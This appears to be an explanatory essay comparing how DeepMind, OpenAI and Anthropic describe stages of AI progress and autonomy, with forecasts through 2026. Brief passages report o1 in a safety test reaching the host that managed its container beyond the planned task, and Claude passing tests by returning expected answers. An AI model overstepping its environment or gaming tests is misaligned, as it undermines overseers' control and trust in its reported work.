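Protein folding is the example for Level 4, at which the AI drives the interaction. But a biologist who uses AlphaFold chooses the protein, enters its sequence, gets back a predicted structure and decides what to do with it. That makes AlphaFold a tool-like system, which belongs at Level 1 or 2 under the paper's own definitions. It was probably placed higher because it is so much better than people at its task, but the second table is meant to separate autonomy from skill. Recommender systems are placed too low. They appear under Level 2, where a person has to invoke the AI, although many of them choose the next video without being asked.

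Some of the risks also seem to be listed at the wrong level. Mass job loss appears at Level 4, but it depends on what AI can do and how cheaply. An employer could dismiss most of a translation department and keep two people to feed documents to a Level 2 system.

In their table, Morris and colleagues list Level 5 autonomy as likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Yet they say that a car able to drive itself anywhere would be a Narrow AI at performance Level 4 or 5, and such a car is about as autonomous as machines get. They could reply that the car isn't an agent in their sense because the passenger still picks the destination. That may be right, but in the table they describe Level 5 autonomy only as "fully autonomous AI" and don't specify who sets the goal.

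The most serious problem is the definition of Level 5. Morris and colleagues say that this level implicitly assumes a system that "can act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and knows when to consult people. Aligned here means roughly that the system does what people intend. Level 5 therefore depends on how the system behaves, while the other levels describe only how people and AI divide the work. If a company let a badly behaved agent run unsupervised for a month, the agent would seem to be at Level 5, but by definition it couldn't be, because it isn't aligned. If the agent did damage, the company could say that it was never really at Level 5. The table also lists misalignment as the first risk of Level 5, even though the definition rules it out.

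Read charitably, "Levels of AGI" means that nobody should use Level 5 without alignment. That requirement belongs in the table's column of things that unlock the level, but the column mentions only performance. A reader who looks only at the table would conclude that high enough performance is sufficient to unlock Level 5.

The levels also run from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous" as capability rises, so although the paper describes them as styles of interaction, the person does less at each higher number. The paper could have named the six roles without numbering them. It says plainly that a lower level can be the better choice, which most roadmaps do not, but it says this in the caption and the text, which are harder to remember than a numbered list.

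The paper's predictions about which autonomy levels each AGI level would unlock were its authors' judgments, made without supporting data, and events have not matched them neatly. Its table listed Level 4 autonomy as likely with Expert AGI. Experienced users of Claude Code often let it run with full automatic approval, which is arguably Level 4 while it lasts, yet in January 2026 Morris and another group of DeepMind colleagues still wrote of AGI as something that many experts expected soon. "Levels of AGI" allows for this by saying that uneven systems may unlock higher autonomy for the particular tasks they are good at, which is surely what happened with code. This exception also makes the predictions hard to disprove, and it means that a model's overall AGI level is a fairly weak guide to how much autonomy people will give it in any one job.

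### What DeepMind has done with the levels since

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues, safety researchers at DeepMind, used the performance scale to set the scope of their plans. They consider systems up to Level 4 and leave novel risks from superintelligence for later work. They also renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they thought described it better, and Morris and colleagues adopted the change.

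Shah and colleagues include both conversational and agentic systems at that level, which fits the idea that equally capable systems can differ in autonomy. They want developers to train models to be aligned, and also to guard against failure by treating the model like an untrusted insider at a company, with limited access and constant monitoring. This seems better than writing alignment into the definition of the top level, because it still works if the training fails.

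The researchers also list design choices that would keep people more involved. A developer could train a system to tell users what it is doing, to check in before any important and irreversible action, and to pause when a user reacts worse than expected. These choices may sacrifice something else of value, and the researchers want to measure how much. Developers can make them without assigning the system a numbered level of autonomy. An agent's autonomy can also vary by action, as when it works alone all day but stops before deleting a database.

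The January 2026 paper dealt with unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (this is Dan Altman of DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive), reinterpret an AGI level as a floor of general capability, above which a model may have tall spikes. To measure the spikes, they compare the model with people on each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

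Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. z is capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extremely good result can't outweigh the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the z values across all tasks. It is 0 for a model that is better or worse than people by the same margin on every task.

In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its index fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to rate a model, and the paper presents the numbers only as an illustration.

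Jaggedness matters for autonomy because a model that is very weak at some skills may depend on people for help with them. The paper suggests that this arguably makes loss of control less likely than with a smoother model. It also hypothesizes that jagged systems will tend to complement workers, while smooth ones could replace workers quickly once the systems are cheap enough. If this is right, a model becomes a more plausible agent when its worst skill improves, whereas improving its best skill mostly makes it a better tool. These are still conjectures, and the paper notes that it gives its authors' opinions, not official DeepMind policy.

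In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe from the original paper, proposed a partial solution to the missing benchmark. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition, social cognition and the executive functions that handle planning and self-restraint. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, have an independent party check the results, and give the same tasks to people. The result would be ten percentiles, one for each faculty, showing how the system compares with people.

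In 2023 the comparison group was adults with the relevant skill, but now it is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This is an easier standard for specialized work, because beating half of all such adults at legal reasoning takes much less skill than beating half of all lawyers. A system above the median on all ten faculties would therefore not automatically be Competent AGI in the earlier sense.

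The new framework has no autonomy levels. It covers abilities that an agent needs, such as planning and operating a computer. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, though they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They leave a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, to separate study. They also insist that anyone deploying a system test it on the actual job. DeepMind's latest measure of progress toward AGI therefore tracks capability, and a company could score highly on it without removing people from any task.

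Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools and the surrounding software, because testing the model alone is becoming impractical and is less informative about real performance. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on the software around it. That software often also determines whether the system stops to ask for permission, so one product may score higher than another partly because its makers let it continue without asking.

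## OpenAI's five levels, with agents as the third

Google DeepMind's researchers put skill and autonomy in separate tables. OpenAI has a single list of five levels: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations.

OpenAI has also explained its levels in far less detail than DeepMind's researchers explained theirs. Nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from news reports and public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

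### How the levels became public

OpenAI's leaders showed the levels to employees at a company-wide meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg first reported them that Thursday, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Most of the information in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* came from an OpenAI spokesperson, who described the meeting and said the company planned to share the levels with investors and other outsiders. An anonymous source added that leaders had demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that OpenAI thought showed new skills close to human reasoning. Bloomberg also reproduced an internal document that briefly defines each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* copied out the definitions.

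Some retellings made the sourcing sound weaker than it was. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, attributed the levels to unnamed sources and wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed them, although a company spokesperson had discussed them with Bloomberg. OpenAI then confirmed them in a post on X on 23 July, quoted in Griffin's (2024) *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running*: "We are developing levels to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress." OpenAI also called the levels a work in progress and promised to share more soon.

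OpenAI does not appear to have published a full version since, so there is no official explanation of what counts as an action or an invention. The few words in the internal document are the closest thing to a definition.

### Two wordings of the same list

Bloomberg's article describes several of the levels differently from the document it reproduced. The differences matter most for Levels 3 and 4.

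| Level | Internal document | Bloomberg's article | Independent action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | AI that can interact with people in conversational language | None beyond replying |
| 2, Reasoners | "Human-level problem solving" | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | None beyond replying |
| 3, Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | Document: a single action is enough. Article: days of work |
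| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations | Document: none. Article: it must supply the idea but need not act on it |
| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same | Probably a great deal, though people could still direct it |

Suppose a man who is moving to another city asks an AI system for help. If the system adds the moving date to his calendar, it has taken an action and so meets the document's definition of an agent. To meet Bloomberg's, it might have to write to six removal firms, follow up with the two that don't answer, compare the quotes and reserve a van, all while he is at work or asleep. He would see only some of its decisions. He could also tell it to ask him before sending each email, and it would still spend several days on the job. So even Bloomberg's longer description sets a minimum duration for the work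 but doesn't specify how closely the system is supervised.

The two wordings of Level 4 differ in who has the idea. A program that finds relevant old patents for an engineer aids in invention, even though the engineer does the inventing. Olivier Toubia, a Columbia Business School professor whom Griffin quotes, thought innovators had in some ways already arrived in 2024, because ChatGPT could suggest a new app with a bit of guidance, then write the code and promotional material. Under Bloomberg's wording, the system has to come up with something new itself. Neither wording specifies who chooses the problem or who finds out whether the invention works.

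The Level 2 standard may be lower than the article's mention of a doctorate suggests. The comparison covers only "basic problem-solving tasks", on which people with a doctorate may do little better than many people without one.

Level 5 has the same wording in both places, but Tom's Guide added to it. It defined the level as doing all of an organization's work "independently" and wrote that the model would run the organization without human input. The document doesn't go that far. An AI system could do all the work of a shipping company's employees while the company's board of directors still set prices and chose which ports to serve.

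Axios wrote that neither OpenAI's five levels nor DeepMind's refer to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. That is true of OpenAI's list and DeepMind's performance scale, but Axios overlooked DeepMind's second table, which ends in fully autonomous AI.

News outlets chose between the wordings or mixed them. Quartz combined the demanding version of Level 3, in which AI can act for several days, with the modest version of Level 4, in which AI helps people develop inventions. The Decoder combined the modest version of Level 3, in which agents can simply perform additional actions, with the demanding version of Level 4, in which AI can make new inventions itself. Both summaries are defensible, but they describe noticeably different scales.

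### Five levels without a common measure

Each level uses a different criterion. Level 1 is defined by how a system interacts, through conversation, and Level 2 by how well it solves problems. Level 3 adds action and, in Bloomberg's wording, the length of time a system can keep acting. Level 4 requires output that is new or contributes to something new. Level 5 concerns the scale of the work, since an organization does more than any one person could and has to coordinate its parts.

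The levels don't measure a single quantity, because a system can reach one level without having passed all the lower ones. An innovator, for example, need not be an agent. Suppose a chemist describes a failing battery to an AI system and asks what might replace its electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes. The system names a compound that nobody has tried and explains why it should work. She makes the compound, tests it for three months and finds that the system was right. The system has come up with an innovation, which satisfies even the stricter wording of Level 4. But it only answered a question, so it is as tool-like as the system that only explained the programmer's crash.

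The reverse case is more familiar. An agent can spend a week rescheduling deliveries without inventing anything, and an organization can operate without inventions or anyone with a doctorate. A car park company could hand all its work to AI systems that solve problems no better than an average employee, provided they were reliable and could work together. Those systems would do what Level 5 describes without meeting the stricter wordings of Levels 2 and 4.

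Taken literally, the document allows a Level 4 system to be less autonomous than a Level 3 system, because an agent (Level 3) acts while an innovator (Level 4) may only assist. In SAE International's driving levels, autonomy never decreases from one level to the next.

One could defend the order as a prediction about which abilities will arrive first, with each making the next easier to build. Altman seems to have meant it roughly this way. Reasoning helps an agent, because a system that plans badly will fail at long jobs, and AI will presumably need to be a capable agent before it can do an organization's work. The argument is weaker for Level 4. Agents that run experiments may help research, but the chemist's system shows that some inventions don't need them.

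The order of the levels has predicted OpenAI's progress fairly well so far. The company released a reasoning model in 2024 and agents in 2025, and it announced a notable mathematical discovery in 2026. But this is poor evidence that the levels reflect a natural order, because OpenAI both wrote the list and decided what to build next.

### From o1 to agents

Altman discussed the levels publicly on 18 September 2024, at a T-Mobile event in San Francisco. OpenAI had just released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says the chain of thought is also useful because it lets people read the model's thinking.

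Altman said that o1 was taking OpenAI from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was far weaker than its successors. He said the move to Level 2 had taken a while, but the most exciting thing about it was that "it enables level three relatively quickly".

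The claim came ten weeks after OpenAI told its staff that it was on the cusp of Level 2. Yet that summer its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, predicted that AI with the ability of someone with a doctorate was about a year and a half away, according to The Decoder. Either progress was faster than she expected or she was applying a stricter standard. Altman told Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024) that o1 was very smart on closed, well-defined tasks in a certain area, which is consistent with either explanation.

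Even reporters at the same T-Mobile event described Level 4 differently. Axios wrote that Level 4 AI can help discover new information, while McKay, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, described innovators as capable of new scientific discoveries. OpenAI had not published a definition, so readers could not tell which description was closer to what it meant.

One of OpenAI's safety tests suggests that little separated Levels 2 and 3 from the start. The testers asked o1 to exploit a weakness in a program in a software container, but the container wasn't running. The model scanned the network, gained access to the machine that managed the containers, and used that access to get the information it needed. So a model Altman placed at the beginning of Level 2 had already taken a series of actions toward a goal, including some the testers had not planned for.

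This supports Altman's view that reasoning leads quickly to agents. It also means the same model could be a reasoner in a chat window and an agent in a test environment that gave it access to a computer.

Cruder agents already existed when OpenAI drew up the list. Tom's Guide mentioned Devin, Cognition's software engineering agent, but discounted it because it relied on existing models, clever prompting and set instructions. OpenAI's internal document doesn't exclude agents built this way, and Devin was able to take actions.

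OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and presented it as one of its first agents. Operator could order groceries or book a table by looking at web pages, clicking and typing in a browser. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked for approval before steps such as placing an order. That same week, Altman tried to lower expectations by responding to rumors that OpenAI had achieved AGI. He wrote that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", as Fortune (2025) reported.

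In July 2025, OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT agent, which gave the model a virtual computer. It combined Operator's ability to use websites with deep research, a product that searched the web at length and wrote reports. The agent asked permission before taking actions with real consequences, and users could interrupt it or take over the browser.

Both products take actions, so they meet the internal document's definition of Level 3. Their jobs usually took minutes, however, which falls short of the several days of work in Bloomberg's definition. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had released agents, but a buyer who had read Bloomberg's description would have found these first Level 3 products disappointing.

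According to The Decoder, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, did not expect agents to act reliably until GPT-6. OpenAI sold agents well before then, but neither wording of Level 3 requires reliability, so Suleyman may have been predicting something harder. Altman may not have expected a clear threshold. The summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* describes the progression from assistants to agents to full applications as continuous rather than discrete.

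The phrase "several days" also became ambiguous as agents improved. Bloomberg's 2024 wording refers to the time an agent spends acting, while OpenAI's later statements usually refer to the time a person would need, as METR's time horizons do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* expected systems that could soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's automated research intern does work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Read strictly, Bloomberg's wording would rank an agent that finishes such a task in three hours below one that takes several days.

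### Has OpenAI reached Level 4?

*AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would be capable of making "very small discoveries" in 2026, and OpenAI was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. These are forecasts of what an innovator, in the stricter sense, would produce.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians had worked on it since then, and a 2005 reference book on such problems called it possibly the best known in its field. This is hard to call a very small discovery, so the forecast was probably too cautious, at least for mathematics.

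The result is good evidence for Level 4 under either wording, since OpenAI credits the disproof to the model. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because a disproof is a text that mathematicians can check, and a system could in principle produce one in answer to a single request. A medical innovation would require trials, and a system that could only write would need people to run them.

OpenAI does not seem to have formally declared that it reached Level 4, but its executives have made larger claims that don't refer to the levels. By July 2026, Altman thought that the singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to foresee, was already here. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported this claim in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, but also cited an expert who said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not prove it. It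 is even less clear what would count against this claim than against a claim to have reached Level 4.

### Where AGI belongs on the list

Goldman objected in July 2024 that OpenAI had published a scale of progress toward AGI that did not include AGI. She asked whether AGI was Level 4, Level 5 or an unannounced Level 6, and where superintelligence would go. The Decoder matched the charter's definition of AGI to Level 5. Tom's Guide also put AGI at the top, but its article included a post from X whose writer thought Level 2 was "just the AGI layer", a model with an average person's IQ.

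OpenAI did not label any of its levels AGI, an omission with possible legal consequences. Goldman explained that OpenAI's board had the power to determine when the company attained AGI, and that Microsoft's license and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. Announcing that it had reached a level labelled AGI would therefore have been awkward for OpenAI. Goldman suspected that the vagueness might be deliberate, which is plausible, though she had no direct evidence. She also observed that "on the verge of Level 2" was a convenient position for the company because it suggested that OpenAI was neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead.

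Another difficulty is that Level 5 goes beyond the human-level ability in Bloomberg's headline. No single person can do the work of an organization, so a Level 5 system would outdo every individual human in at least that respect. OpenAI could answer that organizations consist of people, so ten thousand copies of a system with ordinary human ability might do the work of a large company without any copy being cleverer than its employees. Level 5 would then require many well-coordinated systems but not superintelligence. The document's one line fits this reading and the more ambitious one equally well.

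The lack of tests is harder to excuse. To decide whether a model solves problems at a human level, someone has to choose the problems, the people to compare it with and the passing score, and OpenAI's list specifies none of these. Axios warned that AI companies might be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Without tests, nobody outside OpenAI could have disproved Altman's claim that o1 had brought the company to the beginning of Level 2.

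Toubia objected to the goal. He thought the stages looked more like a plan to make human workers obsolete than a route to AGI, since all except reasoning have more to do with business than with science. He read a lot of intention into five short labels, and he exaggerated when he called them "a roadmap toward taking over the world". But he was right that the last level describes AI that could replace an employer's whole staff. In October 2023, according to PYMNTS, Altman had said that AGI would be "the best tool humanity has yet created". People who use a tool still do the work themselves, as would people with a very good AI adviser, but the list has no higher level for AI that makes people better at their jobs.

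Bloomberg presented the scale as part of OpenAI's effort to help people understand its thinking about safety and the future of AI. None of the five definitions mentions safety, permission or supervision, whereas DeepMind's autonomy table lists risks.

OpenAI can reasonably answer most of these criticisms. Its leaders told staff from the start that the levels were unfinished, and they planned to revise them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. Five names on a slide may be enough to tell employees and investors roughly what the company expected to build, and it would be unfair to judge them by the standards of an academic paper or an engineering code.

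That defense has weakened since July 2024. Within weeks, Altman began using the levels to announce progress, and the promised details do not seem to have come. By 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were describing the company's goals as a "third phase", according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. That phase is unrelated to Level 3. The headline is also in some tension with a scale whose last level is an AI that does an organization's work.

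## Anthropic's path from assisting to pioneering

Anthropic's roadmap has three stages, fewer than OpenAI's five levels, and unlike OpenAI's it includes dates. It appears as a graphic at the end of *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, a product announcement from 24 February 2025. The graphic shows Claude, the company's AI model, assisting in 2024, collaborating in 2025 and pioneering in 2027.

Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reported the text for each stage. Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of Claude relations, restated the stages in a post reproduced in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, adding that the hours of work in 2025 would be "expert-level".

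| Stage | What Claude does | What the stage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assists (2024) | Helps people do their current work better | Benefit to a person, with no amount of work stated |
| Collaborates (2025) | "hours of independent work for you" | Autonomy and length of task, plus skill in Albert's version |
| Pioneers (2027) | "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems that would have taken teams years to achieve" | Kind of output, and the human effort it would otherwise take |

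For example, Claude would be assisting a hydrologist who predicts floods for a small county if it found mistakes in the formulas of a river model she built herself. It would be collaborating if it built the model at her request while she was out inspecting river gauges, and she checked it when she returned. It would be pioneering if it worked out how to predict flash floods on rivers that have no gauges, a problem that research teams have been stuck on for years.

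Autonomy clearly rises between assisting and collaborating. It doesn't have to rise again at pioneering, because the 2027 entry includes nothing about independence. The flash flood method could come from a month of unsupervised work or from one very good answer to the hydrologist's question. OpenAI's Innovators level also leaves out how independently the AI works.

"Collaborates" is also an odd name for independent work. On Google DeepMind's scale, a Collaborator coordinates goals and tasks with a person. The hydrologist instead hands over a job and collects the result, which is closer to delegation. One reader quoted in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* was glad that Anthropic had picked words like "collaborates" and "pioneers", because his own wording for the same graphic would have terrified people.

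The last step is enormous if the stages are read as task lengths. If collaborating means eight hours of a skilled person's work and pioneering means five people working for two years, or about 20,000 hours, task length would have to double a little over 11 times. Doing that in two years would require a doubling about every two months, while METR reported in 2025 that task length had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic may not have meant the stages this way. A discovery often takes a team years because the team tries the wrong ideas first, and a system that has the right idea early can skip most of that work.

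### Claude Code and the person in the loop

Anthropic launched Claude Code as a limited research preview in the same announcement. It said developers could "delegate substantial engineering tasks" from the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It also called Claude Code an "active collaborator" that could edit files, run tests and submit changes while "keeping you in the loop at every step". A developer can delegate a task and still watch every step, but doing so saves less time.

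Anthropic wrote that during early tests Claude Code had finished, in one go, jobs that a person working by hand would usually need at least 45 minutes to do. Like METR's time horizon, this figure refers to human working time, but Anthropic gave no success rate or number of tasks. It was also less than the "hours" in the graphic, so the product had not yet reached the stage assigned to that year.

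Anthropic's staff supervised Claude closely. Catherine Olsson, who had been coding with it at the company, advised people to start from a clean saved version so that they could easily discard Claude's changes, and to keep a file of the mistakes it repeated. She sometimes worked on two machines, one for her and one for Claude, and took over when it suggested a brilliant approach but struggled to implement it. She also warned reviewers to watch for weirder misunderstandings than a human programmer would have. They had reason to be careful, because Anthropic had found that the model occasionally passed software tests by returning the expected answers without solving the general problem.

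Anthropic was moving away from describing Claude as a tool. AI Magazine (2024) quoted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calling Claude "a very eager junior assistant" and "a tool that really wants to help". A year later, Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude 3.7 described the model as "more than a mere tool" and told it that it could lead a conversation. This changed how Claude conversed more than what it could do, since leading a conversation doesn't let a system act outside it.

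In January 2026, Anthropic extended Claude Code's way of working to office tasks with Cowork. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the user gives Claude access to a folder, and Claude plans and carries out the work, reporting its progress instead of waiting for step-by-step prompts. The user is less involved than if Claude consulted her at every step, because she may learn about a step only after Claude has taken it.

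### The country of geniuses in a datacenter

Anthropic's graphic doesn't explain why assistance should lead to breakthroughs within three years. Four months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive and Daniela's brother, had described the kind of system that might produce them. He calls it "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI, gives it six properties, and summarizes them as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

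| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Skill |
| Can use everything a person working remotely can, such as mouse, keyboard and internet, with more skill than the most capable people | Means of acting, and skill |
| Does tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as necessary | Autonomy |
| Has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Means of acting |
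| Can run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Number and speed |
| Copies can work on unrelated tasks or together | Number and coordination |

Only one of the six is mainly about autonomy, and the autonomy it describes is fairly modest. Amodei compares the system to a smart employee, who gets tasks from someone else and asks for clarification when needed. He doesn't require the system to choose its own goals.

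The number and speed of the copies would still make close supervision very difficult. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people. If one reviewer could check the output of a hundred people, the company would need 100,000 reviewers. A country of geniuses would probably work mostly unsupervised even if each copy were no more autonomous than an employee.

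Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means AI as "merely a tool to analyze data". The virtual biologist is at Level 4 on DeepMind's autonomy scale, where the AI drives the work and people do parts of it.

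He also explains why such a system might pioneer discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

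The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because successful ideas seem obvious in hindsight. Nobody knows how many equally promising ideas led nowhere, and an AI system would have to test those too. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He expects slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of living things, and legal requirements such as those for clinical trials to hold back progress, and he rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days. Even if a virtual biologist could work for a week without help, an experiment on aging in mice might still take most of a year.

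### When it is supposed to arrive

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic varied in how confidently it stated its expectations when it later advised the US government on an AI plan. In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction to the same document, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a web post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which was much more cautious.

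Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quoted the firmest wording and gave reasons for skepticism. It said that Anthropic was, to its author's knowledge, the only AI company with official AGI timelines. If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, the prediction in the web post would be wrong, but neither statement in the submission would be.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" of it arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. Fortune (2026) kept the qualifier "may", while Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two. In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he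 was surprised how few people recognized "how close we are to the end of the exponential", according to Founderboat's *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic* (2026).

By June 2026, Amodei was writing that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern of models improving predictably as developers add computing power, continue "for only a year or two longer". In about twenty months, his earliest date had slipped from 2026 to roughly the middle of 2027, while his confidence seems to have grown. That isn't a large slip for a forecast of this kind, but if powerful AI is always forecast to be a year or two away, it can never be overdue. In October 2026, it is still too early to say that even the web post was wrong.

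In the January essay, Amodei also thinks that within one to two years AI may reach a point where the current generation "autonomously builds the next", a form of recursive self-improvement that the 2025 graphic leaves out. Unlike "pioneers", this claim is explicitly about autonomy. Anthropic has since introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads.

### How the stages compare with current systems

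Claude had more or less reached the collaborating stage by the end of 2025, at least in software. EMARKETER's *From chatbot to coworker*, citing CNBC, reported that the Claude 4 models, released that May, could work autonomously for almost seven hours. Amodei cites METR's finding that the later Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours with 50% reliability. The seven hours are the models' working time, whereas the four hours are how long a person would need. Neither figure quite shows "expert-level" work, in the second case because clients would expect a human consultant to succeed at more than half of her assignments.

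People's use of Claude looked more collaborative than the graphic's text suggested. Anthropic studied 100,000 conversations and estimated that the tasks in them would take people 1.4 hours on average without AI. Claude made the estimates, and Anthropic could not count the time people spent checking Claude's work afterwards. The 1.4 hours measures the size of the tasks, not how long Claude worked alone, which in Claude Code was usually less than a minute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that in a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

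The pioneering stage arguably arrived early in mathematics, when a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI disproved an Erdős conjecture. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades, so it is unusually plausible that people would have needed years more. For most results, nobody can check how long a team would have taken, so Anthropic or any other company could claim to have reached the stage on fairly weak evidence.

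### Warning or product plan?

These dates can be read as a warning. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government to test AI models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help AI companies protect their models from theft. These measures are more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. Amodei describes his January 2026 essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake", and later that year he called for the industry to slow down, which would be strange if the forecasts were only advertising. When the government published its plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, which may be true but doesn't show that the predicted date persuaded anyone.

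Alongside the warning in its submission, Anthropic, which sells AI systems, urged the government to find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add such systems to that work.

The graphic is easier to read as a product plan, since it appeared in a product announcement and is about the product. The News International's *Anthropic unveils its smartest AI model and coding assistant* quoted Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, on trying to make improvements "grounded in customer problems". The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code* reported the prediction for 2027 alongside the company's aim to raise revenue from a projected $3.7 billion in 2025 to as much as $34.5 billion in 2027.

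An unsigned comment on Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests that his list of properties could serve as a checklist for building powerful AI, "as Anthropic probably does", but this is a guess. There is better evidence that customers influenced what Anthropic built. Anthropic wrote that it had optimized its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions, and more for the tasks businesses use them for.

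The order of events also suggests that the graphic did not cause Anthropic's move toward agents. EMARKETER, citing The Decoder, reported that Anthropic had abandoned work on chatbots at the end of 2024 to concentrate on complex tasks such as coding and research. "Abandoned" is too strong, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 to users of its free chatbot two months later. But if the shift was real, the company had already chosen its direction when it released the graphic.

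The product plan and the warning also supported each other. In its web post about the submission, Anthropic cited the "increased autonomy" of Claude 3.7 and Claude Code, along with other companies' systems, as evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. The forecast therefore rested partly on Anthropic's own decision to build and sell a coding agent. Anthropic sees no conflict between selling AI and warning about it. In the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, it describes commercial success as "central to our mission" because it allows the company to do research on the most advanced models and influence policy.

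### Augmenting people

Anthropic presents the whole path as a way to help people. It called Claude 3.7 and Claude Code a step toward systems that "truly augment human capabilities", and hoped for a future in which AI "enriches and expands what humans can achieve". Its study of Claude Code sessions gives this view some support. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction, and people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. The hydrologist could get a river model that she couldn't have programmed herself, and her knowledge of the river would help her give Claude better instructions.

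However, Anthropic says the ability to "work autonomously" will help bring this future closer, and greater autonomy can expand what people achieve while reducing their part in it. A county may benefit from better flood forecasts but decide that it no longer needs a hydrologist. Amodei's virtual biologist, which would "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do", could help patients a great deal, but it is hard to see how it would augment biologists. Anthropic's own employees seem to have noticed this tension. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about using AI at work and found both hope and concern.

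## Google's "agentic era" and the universal assistant

Google's executives describe their path toward AGI without numbering its stages, although DeepMind's researchers have separate scales for skill and autonomy. Google presents its products as moving from giving people information to acting for them, with a "universal assistant" as the end product.

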